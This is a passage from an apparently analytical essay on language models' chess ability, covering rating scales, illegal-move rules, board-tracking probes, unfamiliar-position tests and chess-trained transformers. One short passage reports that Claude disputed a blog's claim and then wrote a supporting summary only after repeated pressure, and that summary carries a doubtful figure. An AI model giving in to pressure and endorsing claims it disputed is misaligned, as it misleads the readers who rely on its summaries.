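Part of the disagreement comes from the rating scales. LLM Chess bases its ratings on an engine rated on chess.com, while the third leaderboard uses the Lichess scale, on which the same player usually has a higher rating. The bottom of the scale is also arbitrary. Kolasani and colleagues rate the random mover at about −122, and the Lichess-scale leaderboard assigns it 400, the lowest rating Lichess gives. But a difference of scale would shift GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same direction, so it cannot explain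 why they are level on two lists while GPT-5.5 is near the random mover on the other.

Different rules on illegal moves probably explain much of the difference. LLM Chess offers the model a list of legal moves and allows retries at every turn. The Lichess-scale leaderboard provides no list and lets the model try again after one illegal move, but a second illegal move loses the game.

Small differences in reliability then have large effects. On its highest setting, GPT-5.5 gave a legal move at the first attempt 96.8 per cent of the time. Suppose that each of 40 moves has a 3.2 per cent chance of being illegal, independently of the rest, and that the second such move anywhere in the game means a loss. The chance of at least two is

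1 − 0.968^40 − 40 × 0.032 × 0.968^39 ≈ 0.37

so the model would forfeit 37 per cent of its games however well it played the others. Gemini 4 Carbon's first attempts were legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and the same calculation gives it a forfeit rate of 0.3 per cent.

Forfeits lower a model's rating most when they occur against weak opponents. A model that forfeits 37 per cent of its games and wins the rest scores 63 per cent, even against a player that moves at random. The Elo formula converts that score into a lead of about 92 points, which would give the model a rating of about 492. GPT-5.5's rating on that setting was 501. The match is partly luck, since its opponents were not all random movers and its illegal moves are unlikely to be independent. But the calculation shows how a model can play sound chess most of the time and still have a rating close to a random mover's. The random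 mover has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games on this leaderboard, mostly against older and smaller models. Random moves seldom produce checkmate, which suggests that many of those wins were forfeits.

A forfeit for illegal moves should count as weak chess if the question is whether a model can play a full game. Someone studying whether the model's reasoning carries over to chess might prefer to judge the quality of its legal moves and test the causes of the illegal ones separately.

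Limits on time and tokens can also cause models to lose games. Kolasani and colleagues discard games that end because of a technical fault, such as a timeout, when models play the random mover. They count such games as losses when models play the engine, reasoning that faults would also matter in real use. A model that reasons at length may therefore lose a position on time in one test that it could win in another.

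Puzzle tests introduce a different distortion, because they can overstate how well a model plays full games. In the test *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 501 of 1,000 puzzles, which the project converted to an adjusted Elo rating of 1790. GPT-4 Turbo solved 229, for a rating of 1144. GPT-4o's puzzle rating would be respectable for a club player, yet a slightly later version of the same model won only one game in 30 against an opponent making random moves. A puzzle position always contains a strong continuation, and the solver has to find it only once. In a game, nothing signals the critical moment, and a good move on one turn doesn't make up for losing the queen on the next. A player who blundered on even one move in ten would lose most games against competent opponents.

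A low rating on one of these lists can result from weak moves, illegal moves, slow answers or a harsh scale. The overall trend is more reliable than any single score. On LLM Chess, Epoch AI's puzzles and the Lichess-scale leaderboard, the best models of 2026 score far higher than the best models of early 2025.

### Does chess improve with general ability?

If skill from mathematics, coding and other subjects carries over to chess, models that are better in general should usually be better at chess. Testing this requires a measure of general ability, which no single exam provides, because exams easy enough to distinguish between weak models no longer distinguish between the best ones. Few models have taken every exam.

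The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model m has one ability number, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, and the predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. If the ability is half a unit higher and the slope is 2, the predicted score is σ(1), or about 73 per cent. With a steep slope, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it. The Elo formula is the same curve with a fixed slope of ln(10)/400 and the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty.

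A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. This is possible because the benchmarks have models in common. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on a harder one, B's results allow A and C to be compared. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores. The data alone cannot fix the zero point or the unit size, since adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so the method sets both using one benchmark. Epoch AI's published index uses more convenient units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

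Giving each model a single number is a simplification, but for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, predictions based on it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on average. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a single dominant dimension in the data, because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Much of the remaining variation separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) gives an example of scores that depart from the single-number predictions. Ho and colleagues treat such departures as weak evidence that laboratories train their models for different things.

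The version of the index current in December 2026 covers 59 benchmarks, including Chess Puzzles. A correlation between the index and the puzzle scores is therefore slightly circular, although one benchmark in 59 cannot have much influence. Ratings from full games are not part of the index, so comparing them with it avoids this problem. The table below compares Epoch AI's published index values with ratings on the Lichess scale, using each model's high reasoning setting where it has one.

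| Model | Release | Index | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 129.4 | −53 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 148 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 1334 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 1430 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 1010 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 1963 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 1072 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 2178 |
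| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 1148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 378 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 1587 |

Over the whole range, chess ratings rise with the index. Models with an index below about 140 rarely have a higher rating than the random mover, and none of the strongest players has a low index. The main exception is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model with a chess rating of 1643.

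Among the leading models, a higher score on the index no longer goes with better chess. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models gained nine points on the index, but their chess rating fell by about 1,050 points. Illegal moves partly explain GPT-5.5's low rating, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 almost never made one and were still weaker than GPT-5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays much better than three OpenAI models whose index scores are within a point or two of its own or higher. In this group, the company that made a model is a better predictor of its chess strength than its index score.

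The pattern also depends on the test. Google's models lead in full games on the Lichess scale, but an OpenAI model had the best puzzle score in July. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on LLM Chess, which penalizes illegal moves less. Some of the departure from the index is therefore due to the scaffold rather than the model's understanding of chess.

### What a correlation can show about transfer

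Suppose the relationship had been perfect, with every gain on the index bringing a gain at chess. That would still not establish cross-domain transfer. Let G be a model's general ability, T the amount of chess-specific training it received, and a and b the effects of each on its rating:

rating = a × G + b × T + other influences

Transfer would show up in a. But T is unknown, and it may well grow along with G. Laboratories with more money can train on more of everything, and each generation of models receives later training on a wider range of tasks. If T rises by k for each extra point on the index, then a comparison across models finds that ratings rise by

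a + b × k

per point. From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rating rose by 2,030 points and the index by 12, or about 170 rating points for each index point. All of those 170 points could come from transfer, with k equal to zero. They could equally all come from chess-specific training, with a equal to zero. The ratings and the index are the same in both cases.

The same formula shows why a missing correlation doesn't refute transfer. If a developer trained an earlier model on more chess than a later one, k is negative, and the comparison could fail to show a real benefit from general ability. This could have happened between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

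Models that read much of the internet will inevitably see some chess, but a correlation can still support transfer if their chess-specific training was about equal, because k is then zero. Nobody outside the laboratories can check whether this is true of the leading models. Some companies may also have an incentive to train more on chess than others do, because chess ratings now appear on several public leaderboards, including one run by Google, and a company that cares about its position could add some chess to its training at little cost.

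Sudden jumps in chess rating are particularly suspect. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared 11 weeks after GPT-5.5 and scored 2.4 points higher on the general ability index, but its Lichess-scale rating was 1,209 points higher. At 170 rating points per index point, general ability would account for about 410 of those points. Fewer illegal moves could explain a good part of the rest, since the share of legal first attempts rose from 97.2 to 98.7 per cent. Chess-specific training could also explain it.

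## Where their play breaks down

To play a move, a model has to track where the pieces are, identify the legal moves, choose the best one, and write it in the required format. It can fail at any of these steps. A model that gets its bishop's position wrong has lost track of the board, while one that runs out of tokens before stating a good move has hit a limit of the scaffold. The argument about transfer mainly concerns reasoning, so it matters how much of the weak play has other causes.

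### Illegal moves

Illegal moves are the easiest errors to count. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal. The rate is 47.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022, and 99.8 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting. The models see the current position at every turn, so they don't have to remember the game so far. An illegal move therefore means the model misread the position or misapplied a rule.

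Legality improves a good deal when a model reasons for longer.

| Model | Legal first attempts, little or no reasoning | Legal first attempts, more reasoning | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100.0% | 201 to 1085 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.1% | 96.2% | 175 to 1010 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.4% | 98.3% | 328 to 1755 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 645 to 1072 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.1% | 97.2% | 103 to 378 |

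Some of these figures come from only about 20 games, but they all show the same pattern. A model that had never learned how knights move probably couldn't work it out by reasoning for longer, so these models evidently knew the rules at the lower reasoning setting but failed to apply them reliably.

A model can make legal moves and still play badly. On their high settings, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made a legal first attempt 99.7 per cent of the time, yet GPT-5.2 is rated 1,106 points lower. It chose worse moves, so its weakness lies in judgement or calculation. Claude Fable 5.1 made no illegal first attempts in its four games on the high setting and lost all four.

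The rate of illegal moves also varies between tests of the same model. Claude 3 Opus made an illegal first attempt on 14.6 per cent of its moves on the leaderboard. It answered 46.4 per cent of the puzzles with an illegal move in the 2024 test that gave GPT-4o a rating of 1790. The puzzle test used a different prompt and sharper positions, and either could explain the difference.

### Supplying the legal moves

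If a model's main difficulty is working out which moves are legal, giving it a list of them should help a great deal. *ChessBench*, Claude's summary of ChessBench.ai, reports that such a list raised Claude Opus's rate of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent. The summary treats this result as the decisive evidence that leading models lack an adequate internal model of the board.

The 8 per cent figure deserves caution because it comes without a version number for Claude Opus or a description of the test. In the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026) recounts that Claude at first disputed the post's claim about language models and wrote the summary only after repeated pressure. The figure is also hard to reconcile with results from the Lichess-scale leaderboard, where every version of Claude Opus chose a legal move on its first attempt at least 85 per cent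 of the time.

Even if the numbers are right, the rise from 8 to 73 per cent could mean that the model had trouble working out legal moves, writing them in the right notation, or both. With the list of legal moves in the prompt, the model only had to copy one, so its failures in the remaining 27 per cent of cases can't come from an inability to work them out. Badly formatted answers are a more likely cause. The list could have reduced those too, because it showed the model the required format.

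The summary also attributes low ratings to losing track of the board, but its own figures fit this poorly. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence score but was rated only 1029, which is 120 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Kolasani and colleagues ran a better-documented version of the experiment in reverse, taking away the models' usual option of asking for the legal moves. With both models on low reasoning settings, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random mover fell from 61.7 to 36.7 per cent, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3 to 86.7 per cent. With 30 games per condition, the fall is about twice its standard error, and the rise could be chance. Grok 3 Mini therefore probably needed the list, but there is no sign that o4-mini did.

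The standard test shows the board as a grid of chess symbols. When Kolasani and colleagues replaced the grid with FEN, o4-mini's score rose to 95 per cent, while Grok 3 Mini's barely changed, at 63.3 per cent. The rules and the opponent stayed the same, so much of o4-mini's trouble in the standard test seems to have come from the scaffold. Further experiments, which combined several models in one player, suggested that a model with strong reasoning but poor instruction-following can benefit from a partner with the opposite strengths.

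### From rules to judgement

Wen and colleagues designed ChessQA to test chess skills separately. Its 3,500 questions fall into five groups, arranged roughly in the order people learn the game.

| Group | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List legal moves, detect checks, or give the new position after up to 15 half-moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Find patterns such as pins and forks |
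| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a short winning sequence |
| Position Judgment | 500 | Choose Stockfish's evaluation from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose the human comment that fits the position |

The scoring is strict. If a question asks for every legal move and the model misses one, it gets no credit.

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models in 2025, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 23 runs. Only four runs scored above 50 per cent. GPT-5 with reasoning scored highest, at 79.3 per cent. It scored 97 per cent on the Structural questions but only 40 per cent on Position Judgment, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Across all models, the average score was lowest on Short Tactics, at 17.4 per cent.

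GPT-5's high Structural score is hard to reconcile with a general inability to track a board. It scored 97 per cent, which means about 33 errors in 1,100 questions. In the hardest tracking task, the model is given a starting position and 11 to 15 half-moves, and must write the final position in FEN. If this task has about 100 questions, GPT-5 would have got about two-thirds of the final positions exactly right even if all 33 errors were on this task.

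It must also have been far better than average at tactics, because even with perfect scores on Motifs and Semantic, it could not have reached 79.3 per cent overall without solving more than half of the Short Tactics puzzles. Position Judgment lowered its overall score. The options in that category are evaluations of −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and a choice one step away from the right answer gets no credit.

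We would expect roughly this pattern from a strong general reasoner with little chess practice. Applying exact rules carefully helps with the Structural questions, as it does in mathematics and programming, while judging which side stands better usually takes experience of how similar positions turn out. The pattern does not prove transfer, however, because GPT-5's training data could have contained many more rule exercises and puzzles than evaluated positions.

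Reasoning raised scores by 14.7 percentage points on average. Among the examples Wen and colleagues give, GPT-5 gained the most, going from 44.0 to 79.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 41.7 to 51.8 per cent. GPT-5's answers grew from about 1,200 tokens to about 9,100. A person could explain the solution to a chess puzzle in far fewer words.

Wen and colleagues also read through the answers that GPT-5 got wrong with reasoning switched on. Some errors were failures of board tracking, in which it had a knight on the wrong square or included a piece that did not exist. Others were failures of reasoning, in which it had the right position but misapplied a rule. It also sometimes reached sound conclusions and then gave a different move, or answered that a question had no solution when it had one. Both of these look like failures to turn an analysis into an answer.

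To test how much misreading the position mattered, Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt. Performance improved significantly. All the information in the list was already in the FEN, but FEN takes some work to read. In `4k3`, the model has to count four empty squares to place the king on the fifth file. Some of the apparently bad chess is therefore difficulty with reading a compressed notation.

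### The world-model argument

In June 2025, Gary Marcus drew a much stronger conclusion from illegal moves, arguing in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models lack world models. By this he means stable internal representations of things in the world that a system keeps up to date. An ordinary chess program has a world model because it stores the piece on each square and updates that record after every move.

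According to Marcus, a language model can play the opening without anything like this because it has seen the same moves many times. By the middle of the game, familiar sequences have run out and the model starts making illegal moves. In one of his examples, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from the enemy queen. Marcus also quotes the blog of the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who reported that o3 made illegal moves after as few as four moves.

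Chess is supposed to be an easy case for language models, because the rules never change and the training data presumably includes both the rules and a vast number of games. Marcus argues that if they still have no reliable model of the board, they are unlikely to have one of anything more complicated. He describes a similar failure at tic-tac-toe, which takes almost no practice. When he replaced the X's and O's with y's and z's, xAI's Grok 3 lost in four moves, did not detect the loss and kept playing. Marcus renewed the argument after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

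Marcus's examples show that a model can state a rule and break it, but not how often this happens. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, 99.2 per cent of o3's first attempts were legal. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves would be 1 − 0.992^40, or about 27 per cent, so anyone who played o3 a few times would probably see one. A representation that fails this often may not count as stable by Marcus's standard. But then the disagreement is about reliability, which has improved since he wrote. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 8 per cent.

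Nor does an illegal move show that a model has no representation of the board, since it could have an imperfect one. Researchers can look for such a representation directly with a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to read information from a model's internal activity. In chess, the procedure starts with feeding a game record to the model and saving the list of numbers, h, that one of its layers produces. For each square s, the researcher then trains a table of weights, W_s, to predict what stands there:

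probabilities for square s = softmax(W_s × h)

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the 13 possible states of a square: six kinds of white piece, six kinds of black piece, and empty. The researcher then tests the probe on games it has not seen. If it succeeds, the model's activity contains the position in an easily extracted form.

A result of this kind exists for chess, although the only solid one Marcus knew of was for a small model trained on the board game Othello. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) with about 50 million parameters to predict the next character in millions of game records from Lichess. He never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet probes of its internal activity could identify the contents of about 99 per cent of squares. When Karvonen altered that activity to erase a piece from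 the network's internal board, the network usually made moves that were legal in the altered position, so it was using the internal board to choose its moves.

This shows that next-token prediction can produce a model of a chessboard, though an imperfect one. At 99 per cent accuracy per square, a 64-square board would contain at least one mistake almost half the time if mistakes were independent. A study from MIT found similar flaws when models played Othello and navigated New York. According to IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?*, the models produced valid moves and directions with high accuracy, yet almost all of them failed stricter tests of whether they had a coherent model of their surroundings. Models trained on random moves did better than those trained on good play, because random moves had exposed them to many more situations.

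Karvonen's experiment shows that this kind of network can learn to track the board, but it doesn't show whether any particular general-purpose language model has done so. The network was trained only on chess, so tracking the board was the best way to reduce its errors. Chess is a tiny fraction of a general model's training text, and the model needs the same capacity to predict everything else. It could reduce its errors more by learning other things and relying on rough patterns for chess.

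Evidence from general models is more direct. The 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct moves without writing out any reasoning first, yet 99.6 per cent of its first attempts on the Lichess-scale leaderboard were legal, so it must have been working out the position from its input somehow. Reasoning models can also write out the position and update it as they consider moves. Marcus might not accept that written position as an internal model, but it serves the same purpose in choosing a legal move.

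### Unfamiliar positions

Marcus's claim that models get lost once familiar moves run out suggests a systematic test. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, carried one out. Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of the leading models, so they used a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players to estimate how familiar a position was likely to be. They then put together three sets of 500 positions:

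- Familiar positions came from well-known openings and appeared in at least 1,000 games in the database.
- Less familiar positions came from playing ten random moves for each side, and did not appear in the database at all.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares. Most could never occur in a sensible game.

Each model received a position in FEN and had to recommend a move and briefly explain it. Stockfish then measured how many centipawns the move lost compared with the best one. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

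The table shows how often the models made an illegal move. The GPT figures are for moves written as a starting square and a destination square, and the other two rows are for moves written in standard chess notation.

| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
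| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The quality of the legal moves fell too. In familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 26 centipawns per legal move, roughly a quarter of what a random choice would lose. In the random positions it lost 537 centipawns per legal move, and none of the GPT models without extended reasoning did better than a random choice. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that these models rely on patterns from familiar positions and lack a robust understanding of the game.

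Part of Claude's high rate of illegal moves comes from the test setup. The prompt specified a brief answer in a fixed format, and the test cut off Claude's responses at 1,024 tokens. In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude began to reason in ordinary text and hit the limit. Without those responses, the rate falls from 72.0 to 54.3 per cent. That is still very high, but the remaining positions are not a random sample and may be the easier ones.

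A bigger complication is that the player to move was in check in 54 per cent of the random positions, against 3.4 per cent of the less familiar and 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. A player in check may only make moves that end the check, which rules out moves that would otherwise be legal. Pleiss and colleagues found that these positions accounted for 57 to 97 per cent of the illegal moves in the random set, depending on the model. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9 per cent of the random positions where it was in check and in only 0.9 per cent of the others.

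GPT-5 could therefore apply the rules to a bizarre arrangement of pieces almost perfectly, provided it had time to reason and was not in check. Its remaining weakness with checks may be partly due to the notation. Game records usually mark a checking move with a plus sign, but FEN does not mark checks, so the model has to trace the lines of attack from every enemy piece to find one.

Check explains only part of the rise in illegal moves. When Pleiss and colleagues excluded all positions with a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7 per cent in the less familiar positions to 51.7 per cent in the random ones. The other models showed the same pattern. When they did little reasoning, the models applied the rules less reliably to unfamiliar boards.

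### What extra reasoning adds

GPT-5 played far better with moderate reasoning than with minimal reasoning. Its average loss, including illegal moves, fell by 77 per cent in the familiar positions, 85 per cent in the less familiar ones and 65 per cent in the random ones. It also used more tokens as the positions became less familiar, from about 3,400 in the familiar set to 17,000 in the random set.

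Pleiss and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to measure how efficient the reasoning was:

familiar: 77.2% / 3.43 thousand tokens ≈ 22.5% per thousand tokens

random: 64.7% / 16.95 thousand tokens ≈ 3.8% per thousand tokens

They infer from this decline that reasoning mostly amplifies what a model has memorised. The calculation is weak support for that, because most of the decline comes from the larger number of tokens rather than a smaller improvement. A person would also think longer about a strange position than about a standard opening, and we wouldn't conclude from this that their thinking was a form of memory. Reasoning also helped most, in percentage terms, in positions missing from the database, which is odd if it only amplifies memory.

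The comparison between model generations has a similar problem, because Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, average loss fell by about 70 per cent in familiar positions but by only 6 per cent in random ones, which they take as a sign that newer models are mostly getting better at recall. But longer reasoning was one of the main improvements in models between 2024 and 2025, so the test left out much of GPT-5's advantage.

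The same caution applies to the newest models in the study. Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and both ran on their lowest settings. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 with minimal reasoning and 1866 with medium reasoning, so results from the weaker setting are a poor guide to what the model can do. All three companies have since released models that play better chess.

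Newer models have done better on other tests of unfamiliar positions. On Epoch AI's chess puzzles, which also start from random moves and so resemble the less familiar set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64 per cent in July 2026. In another test, described on Lichess, testers rotated or reflected the board, or swapped the colours, and asked the models to evaluate the position again. A model that understands the position should give the same answer if the change makes no difference to the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo gave highly consistent evaluations. However, pawns move in only one direction, so turning the board around without also swapping the colours does change the game.

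### A network trained only on chess

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by training their own model. It was a transformer with 270 million parameters, much smaller than a leading language model, and it learned only chess. They trained it on about 528 million positions from Lichess games, each paired with Stockfish's choice of move. From this data they removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. They could therefore test the model on these positions knowing that it had not trained on any of them.

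Nothing in the test forced the network to choose a legal move.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
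| White has 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's ability to make legal moves carried over much better than its ability to choose good ones. Even in the last row, where White could have fifteen knights, nine moves in ten were legal. Mészáros and colleagues also found that, early in training, the network learned to move only its own pieces before it learned the rest of the rules. They argue that it had learned rules it could apply separately to new situations, rather than just memorizing familiar boards.

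The second column of results probably exaggerates how badly strategy carried over. A side with three queens often has many winning moves, but the network gets credit only for the one Stockfish ranks first. In puzzles, where there is usually only one good move, the unfamiliar pieces lowered its score by less than three percentage points. Shuffled starting positions also have several reasonable first moves. The network matched Stockfish's move in 22.7 per cent of these positions, while a random choice among about 20 legal moves would match it in about 5 per cent.

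The network failed more clearly in positions with many knights. Winning with four rooks and fifteen knights against a lone king should be easy, but the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8 per cent of the time. It had presumably learned how to win with normal sets of pieces, but it did not adapt this to such an unusual one. In full games of Chess960, it was weaker than engines that search ahead, though the gap was smaller against people on Lichess.

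By contrast, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made legal moves in only 35 per cent of the random positions. Both models are transformers, and neither had much opportunity to write out its reasoning. GPT-5's test was harder, though. Against a lone king, White can never be in check, so almost any move that follows the normal movement of the pieces is legal. In more than half of GPT-5's random positions, a king was in check.

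Even so, the small network makes it unlikely that the language models' illegal moves come from a basic limit of the transformer. Their training data is a more plausible cause. The network was trained on half a billion examples of turning a FEN position into a move, whereas a language model's training data probably contains chess mostly as move lists and prose.

### Harder positions or missing ability

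The decline in move quality away from familiar positions could simply mean that the other positions are harder. A chess engine's results give some idea of how much harder. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself, with two seconds per position. Its average loss rose about 14-fold, from 3.9 centipawns in one set to 53.7 in another, presumably the familiar and the random positions. The increase was about 16-fold for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and about 25-fold with moderate reasoning.

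The engine, an extremely strong chess player, thus also did much worse in relative terms when the pieces were scattered. This doesn't fully separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, since the engine had also learned from games with normal starting positions. But it means that a steep decline is compatible with real chess ability. In absolute terms the difference remains enormous, since even in its worst set the engine lost only about half a pawn per move.

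Illegal moves are better evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. Pleiss and colleagues argue that someone who knows the rules should become slower on a strange board, but not less accurate. They cite an experiment in which novice and expert players looked for checks in an unfamiliar notation. The players slowed down, but their error rates stayed below 1 per cent. That task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded board, and no people have tried the positions that Pleiss and colleagues used. Still, a competent player with plenty of time seems very unlikely to make an illegal move in 12 per cent of those positions, as GPT-5 did with moderate reasoning.

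None of this directly measures cross-domain transfer. Going from familiar to unfamiliar chess positions is generalisation within one domain, and a model could do it badly even if training in mathematics had helped its chess. The random positions are still useful because they leave very little for a model to recall, so any skill it shows there is more likely to come from reasoning.

On that reading, the most informative result is the difference between GPT-5's two settings. With minimal reasoning, it made illegal moves in 65 per cent of the random positions, and its legal moves were about as good as random ones. With moderate reasoning, the illegal moves fell to 12.4 per cent, and the average loss on legal moves fell from 537 to 186 centipawns. A general habit of working through problems step by step evidently improves play, even in positions no one has played before. If that habit came from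 training in mathematics and code, the improvement is an example of transfer. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-5's training to rule out that some of the improvement came from training on chess.

A cleaner test of generalisation would use rare positions that match familiar ones in material, number of legal moves and whether the king is in check. Pleiss and colleagues suggest part of this as future work, along with testing human players on the same positions. They doubt a complete match is possible, because a position that resembles a familiar one in every respect is no longer very unfamiliar.

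## What chess data and chess training explain

Critics of the argument from weak chess say that language models play badly mainly because no laboratory has taught them chess properly. If so, a model trained on more chess data should play better than one trained on less, even when the second model has greater general ability.

### A 2023 model that played well

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a piece of text instead of answering messages in a chat. Users soon found that it played chess at a rating of about 1800. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to Lichess. Each prompt was the beginning of a PGN record whose heading named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and the model supplied the next move. It made no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves. It also beat Carlini,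 a casual player, while GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

Later measurements of the 2023 model's rating were slightly lower. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reported a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess. The model's rating of 1643 on the Lichess-scale leaderboard is still well above those of o1 and GPT-5.4. Both of these are far better at mathematics, so general ability cannot explain why they rank lower at chess.

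The likely explanation is that OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, like GPT-4, on PGN records of games between players rated 1800 or higher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), an OpenAI paper about whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, describes this choice of games for GPT-4 in an appendix. The claim about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is an inference from GPT-4's training data, though a natural one.

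The model's style of play is consistent with learning from human games. Carlini gave the model the start of the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The sensible reply is to develop pieces normally, but the model brought out its own king, as people do when they join in the joke.

Carlini also ran a more systematic test with puzzles from Lichess games. For each puzzle, he replaced the game's real history with a bizarre but legal series of moves that led to the same position. The model then did only about half as well. He offers two explanations. The strange moves may have suggested a game between weak players, so the model played weakly to match, or they may have made it lose track of the board. In either case, a player that worked out its moves from the position alone would do equally well with either history, so the model's skill depended heavily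 on input that looked like a normal game record.

### Why the chat models did worse

GPT-4 had learned from strong players' games too, yet as a chat model it played worse. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight investigated by testing 13 language models against Stockfish on its weakest setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, lists the four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

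- Large base models (models that have had only pretraining) can play chess, but the training that turns them into chat models destroys the skill.
- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from more chess games than the others.
- Some versions of the transformer are better suited to chess.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model learns chess only if games make up a large enough share of the total.

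The first explanation does not easily account for other companies' models, because Dynomight found no comparable gap between their base and chat versions. If pretraining on ordinary internet text were enough, those base models should have played well.

A second round of tests, which Willison summarises, focused on the prompt. Dynomight added three worked examples, each with a list of moves and a valid reply, which greatly improved the model's play. So did asking the model to repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own. With such prompts, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so chat training had evidently hidden GPT-4o's skill without destroying it. Repeating the moves probably works because it puts an unbroken game record directly before the new move, as in the PGN files from which the model learned.

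The prompt format matters even after chess-specific training. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a June 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo on chess, which means training it further on chess examples. The model played much better when it was given the game as a single block of moves than as alternating chat messages.

These results complicate both sides' arguments. GPT-4o almost certainly had good chess data, but in the ordinary test it hardly ever beat an opponent that moved at random. It would have been wrong to infer from that result that OpenAI had neglected chess.

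### Transformers trained only on chess

If data is what matters, a transformer trained on enough chess data and nothing else should play well. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days.

Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns converts to a winning chance:

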